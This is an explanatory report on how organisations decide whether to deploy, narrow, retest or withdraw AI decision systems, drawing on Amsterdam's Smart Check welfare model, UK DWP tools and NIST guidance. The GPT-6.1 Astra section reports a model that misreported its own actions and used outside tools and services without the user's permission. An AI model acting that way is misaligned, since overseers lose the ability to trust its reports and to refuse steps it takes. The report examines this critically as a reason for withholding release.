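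Many providers will have no answer to the question about reviewers. If so, the council can plant errors in copies of old cases before launch and mix 25 of them into a week's ordinary work. The result will be imprecise, but if staff catch only five of the errors, their true catch rate is very unlikely to be above 40 per cent. Hopkins also advises organisations to count the time spent checking, because it can exceed the time the tool saves.

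## Who decides, and when should the answer be no?

Test results alone don't settle whether to use a system, so someone has to decide whether to deploy it, deploy it for a narrower use, fix it and test it again, or not deploy it. That person should judge the system by how it performed with the reviewers in the tests. If those reviewers missed half of the errors, the organisation has to decide whether it can accept that, because it has no reason to expect them to catch more after launch.

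### The four outcomes

Suppose a benefits agency has tested software on 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them from people with irregular earnings. The errors in the second and third rows are those that remain after officers review the software's decisions.

| | Errors, irregular earnings (1,000 claims) | Errors, everyone else (9,000 claims) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 150 | 750 | 900 |
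| Software with review for all claims | 250 | 350 | 600 |
| Officers alone for irregular earnings, software with review for the rest | 150 | 350 | 500 |

The software cuts total errors by a third but makes decisions worse for people with irregular earnings. Launching it for everyone and telling officers to take special care with this group would mean relying on an improvement that nobody has measured, because the 250 errors are the ones left after the officers' checks. If the agency thinks officers would do better with payslips in front of them, it can test that. Meanwhile, it can use the software for everyone else if it can tell the two groups apart before the software decides.

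| Outcome | When to choose it |
|---|---|
| Deploy | The use is lawful and defensible. The system and its reviewers met every limit set before the test, for each main group. Decisions are at least as good as under the best alternative, and the benefits justify the cost. |
| Deploy for a narrower use | All of this is true for some cases or tasks, and the organisation can keep the system away from the others. |
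| Fix and retest | The organisation knows the probable cause of the failure, has a specific remedy, and can test it on new cases before relying on it. |
| Do not deploy | Even a perfect system would be unacceptable, a better alternative exists, nobody has a credible remedy, or the organisation cannot afford the review that it tested. |

An organisation can also narrow a use after launch. DWP, the UK welfare department, used to suspend Universal Credit payments automatically when an AI fraud detector flagged an account. It later dropped that policy, according to Big Issue's *DWP should never use AI to suspend benefit claims, experts insist*. Narrowing the use before launch would have spared claimants the suspensions.

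"Fix and retest" is the easiest outcome to abuse, because it lets a project continue without anyone admitting that it has failed. If a team can retest as often as it likes, a bad system may eventually pass by luck. A decision to fix and retest should therefore set a deadline and limit the number of attempts.

### Who should hold the decision?

One named senior person should sign the decision and answer for the results. If a committee approves a system, each member can later blame the others. That person needs the power to refuse, and neither their bonus nor their public reputation should depend on the launch.

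People independent of the project should check the evidence, with access to the full test results and a way to raise concerns with someone senior to the owner. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes such an arrangement for the company's most capable models. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) added that the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. That power is important because the leadership can overrule the advisers and has commercial reasons to launch.

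The people affected should take part in the decision too, because others are poor at guessing what they think. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* summarises a study in which people who did not receive benefits systematically overestimated how much recipients trust AI, even when they were paid to judge this realistically. Offering a hypothetical right of appeal increased recipients' trust only slightly, so a manager can't assume that a promise of human review will satisfy the people affected.

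NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US standards agency, has two points at which an organisation decides whether to continue. It groups the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** Senior executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and the organisation plans how to retire systems safely.
- **Map:** The organisation describes the system's purpose, setting, benefits, costs and human oversight. It then makes an initial decision on whether to go ahead.
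- **Measure:** It tests the system and involves assessors who did not build it.
- **Manage:** It decides whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. It considers alternatives without AI, records the remaining risks, and makes someone responsible for switching the system off if necessary.

Under NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, an organisation facing an unacceptable risk should stop until it can manage that risk. But each organisation sets its own risk tolerance, so one with a high tolerance can follow every step and still launch a poor system. Version 1.0 of the framework is still current, although NIST is revising it. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, but that instruction does not concern the decisions on whether to proceed.

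Green would take the final decision away from the agency that wants the system. The agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, using the test evidence he calls for, and publish that justification. It could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. This would let outsiders challenge weak evidence while the system was still easy to refuse. However, voters may approve a harsh system that affects only an unpopular minority, such as people suspected of benefit fraud, so public approval cannot replace legal limits. Companies have no electorate, but they can publish their reasons and give independent board members the power to refuse.

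The legal scholar Johann Laux also wants decisions justified. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), he starts from the evidence that human overseers are unreliable and borrows six principles from the way democracies guard against bad rulers: justification, time-limited mandates, collective decisions, limits on each institution's powers, accountability that courts can enforce, and transparency. Under the justification principle, an organisation would have to give reasons for relying on human oversight instead of presenting it as an obvious good. The principle of time-limited mandates suggests that approval of an AI system should expire unless someone renews it.

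A useful written justification would fit on a few pages. It would name the best alternative, give the error rates after review for each main group, answer the main objections, and list the results that would lead to withdrawal. The owner would have to sign a statement such as "we expect 600 wrong decisions in every 10,000, after review", which is harder than signing a promise that a human will check everything.

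### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how hard the city tried to avoid the failures of earlier Dutch systems. The city consulted experts and tested the model for bias. The final model used 15 characteristics, excluding gender, nationality and age, and staff could see what contributed to each score.

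It also planned several layers of human review. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision. Staff would be trained and instructed to prevent automation bias. The first employee could drop a wrong flag before it harmed the applicant. But once an investigation began, officials could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home, and the benefit might arrive late.

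In the first tests, the model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city changed how much weight the model gave to past cases from different nationalities, and most of this bias disappeared. But when the city used the model on live applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than others, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also led to more investigations, while the chance that a flagged application deserved one barely changed.

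The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It describes the model as apparently better than the old method, with fewer false alarms and inconclusive results on bias. The comparison is hard to settle because accounts of the pilot conflict. According to the Pulitzer Center, staff reviewed the same applications alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced their screening, which left the city with nothing to compare it with.

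The project team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped it instead, because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed the following April.

In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates called for the project to end. They argued that processing everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age from the model in response to their advice but went ahead with the pilot. Elected councillors learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. Under Green's proposal, they would have had to approve it first.

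The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. It also gave up projected savings of €2.4 million a year and the prospect of sparing up to 125 people from debt collection, though both projections assumed that the model worked.

The alderman was probably right to refuse another round. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city could easily have reduced the number of flags by raising the score needed to trigger one. But nobody had explained why the bias had reversed, so the team had no specific remedy to test.

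### Prototypes at the UK welfare department

*The Independent* reported that DWP has dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes. One was Aigent, which summarised evidence for decision letters so that disabled people would get their payments sooner. Others were meant to improve staff training and jobcentres. *The Guardian* revealed the decisions in January 2025 after freedom of information requests, and reported that officials had found it hard to make such systems scalable, reliable and thoroughly tested.

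When DWP drops a prototype, some of the loss falls on claimants who might have received faster decisions. But a prototype affects few people, and the department can return to the idea when the technology improves. These refusals are weaker evidence of good judgement than Amsterdam's, because organisations drop prototypes for many ordinary reasons and DWP has not published a full account of each decision.

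Sometimes an organisation closes an AI tool because something better has appeared. In May 2026 the UK's technology department closed four AI tools, including Redbox, which helped civil servants summarise policy. The minister said the pilots had shown how AI could make work more efficient, but that newer, widely available products had overtaken several of them (Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026)).

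### OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model was better than the company's earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

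Researchers had raised concerns during internal tests. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

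Both faults would have undermined human review. A user who checks an agent's work often starts from its report of what it did, and can refuse only the steps it asks permission to take. OpenAI could have released the model with a warning to supervise it closely, but users would have had to rely on unreliable information to do so.

OpenAI gave up a more capable product shortly before launch and said it would concentrate on making future models safer. It acted as a provider, so its decision protected every potential deployer. But outsiders had to rely on its account of what the tests found and how far the model fell short.

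### What made stopping possible?

Amsterdam and OpenAI both had test results and someone with the authority to act on them. Amsterdam had also written down its aims in advance: fewer investigations, a higher share that found a problem, and no bias against vulnerable groups. In all three cases, the old way of working was still available when the organisation stopped: Amsterdam's caseworkers could still screen applications, DWP staff could carry on as before, and OpenAI's customers could use the previous model.

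Politics made it easier for Amsterdam to stop, because Groot Wassink had more to lose by continuing. The scandal over Dutch parents falsely accused of fraud had brought down the national government in 2021, and he told councillors that he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify.

Officials who have publicly promised a reform usually face the opposite incentive. Universal Credit, a huge reform of the benefits system that did not depend on AI, was in deep trouble by early 2014. Stephen Brien, who advised the minister responsible, says in the Institute for Government's *From Disaster to Completion* (2026) that it might have been stopped if its worst technical and political moments had coincided. The government persevered and eventually completed the reform, but the timing of a political crisis is a poor basis for deciding whether a system works.

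Money already spent has a similar effect, although it should not influence the decision, because stopping will not recover it. Even when that money is ignored, continuing may be the better choice. Suppose another year of work on Smart Check would have cost €200,000 and had a one-in-ten chance of producing a system that saved €2.4 million a year. The expected saving would have been €240,000 for each year of use, so the extra work might have been worthwhile financially. The argument against it was that applicants would have borne the risk of further live tests. A buyer can make refusal easier by signing a contract that lets it leave without penalty if the system fails its local tests.

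Claims about performance can also keep a weak system in use. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that DWP's machine-learning model for Universal Credit advances directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that officers then refused. The department's most senior official told MPs that its wider improvements had prevented considerably more fraud. DWP did not answer when asked whether the model had saved more than it cost. A spokesperson said instead that it was three times better at identifying fraud risk and that "real people always make the final call". Both statements could be true of a system that is not worth running, because a model that finds three times as much fraud as random checks may still find little if those checks find very little.

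DWP is retraining the model while still using it. That would be reasonable if the department had shown that claimants were better off with the current version than with the other controls alone. It has not published such a comparison.

### What if people make worse decisions?

Rejecting a flawed system can do harm, because the people who continue to make the decisions may make more mistakes than the system would. These mistakes attract less attention, because organisations are rarely investigated for not using a tool. In the invented benefits example, an agency that rejected the software would leave 400 more errors in every 10,000 claims than one that deployed it for the narrower use.

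Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can make policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. One study he cites, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, used data on arrests in New York City to compare judges with a machine-learning model that predicted which defendants could safely go home before trial. In a simulation, following the model's predictions could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime.

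Amsterdam's existing process, which relied on caseworkers, was flawed too. When the city tested it, it found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. More than half of the investigations of new applications found no wrongdoing. Ending the pilot meant returning to this process. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, told the journalists that ending the pilot was "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

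Given this objection, approval cannot require certainty. Hilde Weerts, a researcher on algorithmic fairness, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that it is almost impossible to prevent discrimination in algorithms completely, and that one can only really establish it after it has happened. A city's caseworkers could not meet a standard of certainty either. Organisations need a limit they can measure and a comparison with what they would otherwise do.

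A fair assessment compares the AI system with the best available alternative, which may be better than current practice. Amsterdam could have used what it learned to correct its caseworkers' bias, or hired more caseworkers. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. An agency that compares new software only with a neglected manual process may credit the software with improvements that staff training could have achieved.

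The New York result also comes from a simulation with past cases, so no judge acted on the model's advice. In the Dane County trial, a judge saw a formula's recommendations, but the judge's decisions did not improve significantly.

The error rate may also not show how errors accumulate. Suppose officers get 9 per cent of claims wrong at random, and a claimant has to reapply each year. Her chance of being wrongly refused three years in a row is less than one in 1,000. If software misreads her kind of earnings, it may refuse her every year, even if its overall error rate is only 6 per cent. Software also makes it easier to handle more cases. An agency that cuts its error rate from 9 to 6 per cent but investigates twice as many people will make a third more errors. Robodebt, which followed fixed rules, grew this way once staff no longer had to investigate each mismatch.

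Scale can also work in a system's favour, because an engineer can correct a fault for everyone at once, whereas retraining hundreds of officers takes months. But someone must first find the fault and have permission to fix it.

If a system still does better than the best alternative, the organisation should use it despite its flaws, starting with a limited live trial. If the organisation rejects a system, it should make someone responsible for improving the existing process. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but has repeatedly postponed it.

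### When should a system be withdrawn?

Approval applies to the system and the reviewers that the organisation tested. If managers later double the number of cases each reviewer has to check, the test no longer describes the arrangement in use, even if the software is unchanged. The organisation should write down before launch what would lead it to pause or withdraw the system:

- The share of wrong decisions in a random sample rises above the limit, overall or for any main group.
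- Reviewers' catch rate on planted errors falls below the minimum, or their false override rate rises above the maximum.
- Appeals succeed much more often than expected.
- The provider changes the model, or staff use it for a new task, without a new test.
- The expected benefits fail to appear by an agreed date.
- The system contributes to a serious harm that the tests did not predict.
- A court or regulator finds the use unlawful.

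A rising override rate is often the earliest warning, because the organisation can see it without waiting for appeals or outcomes. Suppose officers review 1,000 decisions a month and normally change 50. The number will usually vary between about 36 and 64 by chance, so a month with 75 needs an explanation. The agency should also count overrides separately for each main group, because overrides could double among people with irregular earnings and barely change the total.

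The rise may mean the software has become less accurate, perhaps because the claimants or the rules have changed. It may also mean new staff are changing correct decisions. To find out, the agency can have experienced people work out the right answers for a sample of recent cases without seeing the software's output. If the software is at fault, telling officers to keep correcting it is only a stopgap, because they will also miss some errors. If the overrides are mostly wrong, the agency should correct the training or guidance instead of withdrawing the software. The agency should also investigate a sudden fall in overrides, because officers may have stopped checking the software's output.

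These triggers work best if they pause the system automatically, so that the owner has to give written reasons to restart it. If a trigger only starts a discussion, the system keeps running for as long as people disagree. Some deployers will also have a legal duty under the EU's AI Act to suspend high-risk AI. The organisation needs enough trained staff to take over during a pause, and should practise the handover before a real one is needed.

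Withdrawing a system also leaves its earlier decisions in force. An agency that switches off faulty fraud software still has to find the people it wrongly accused, repay them and correct their records. It can do this only if it recorded which version of the software handled each case, what the output was and whether a reviewer changed it.
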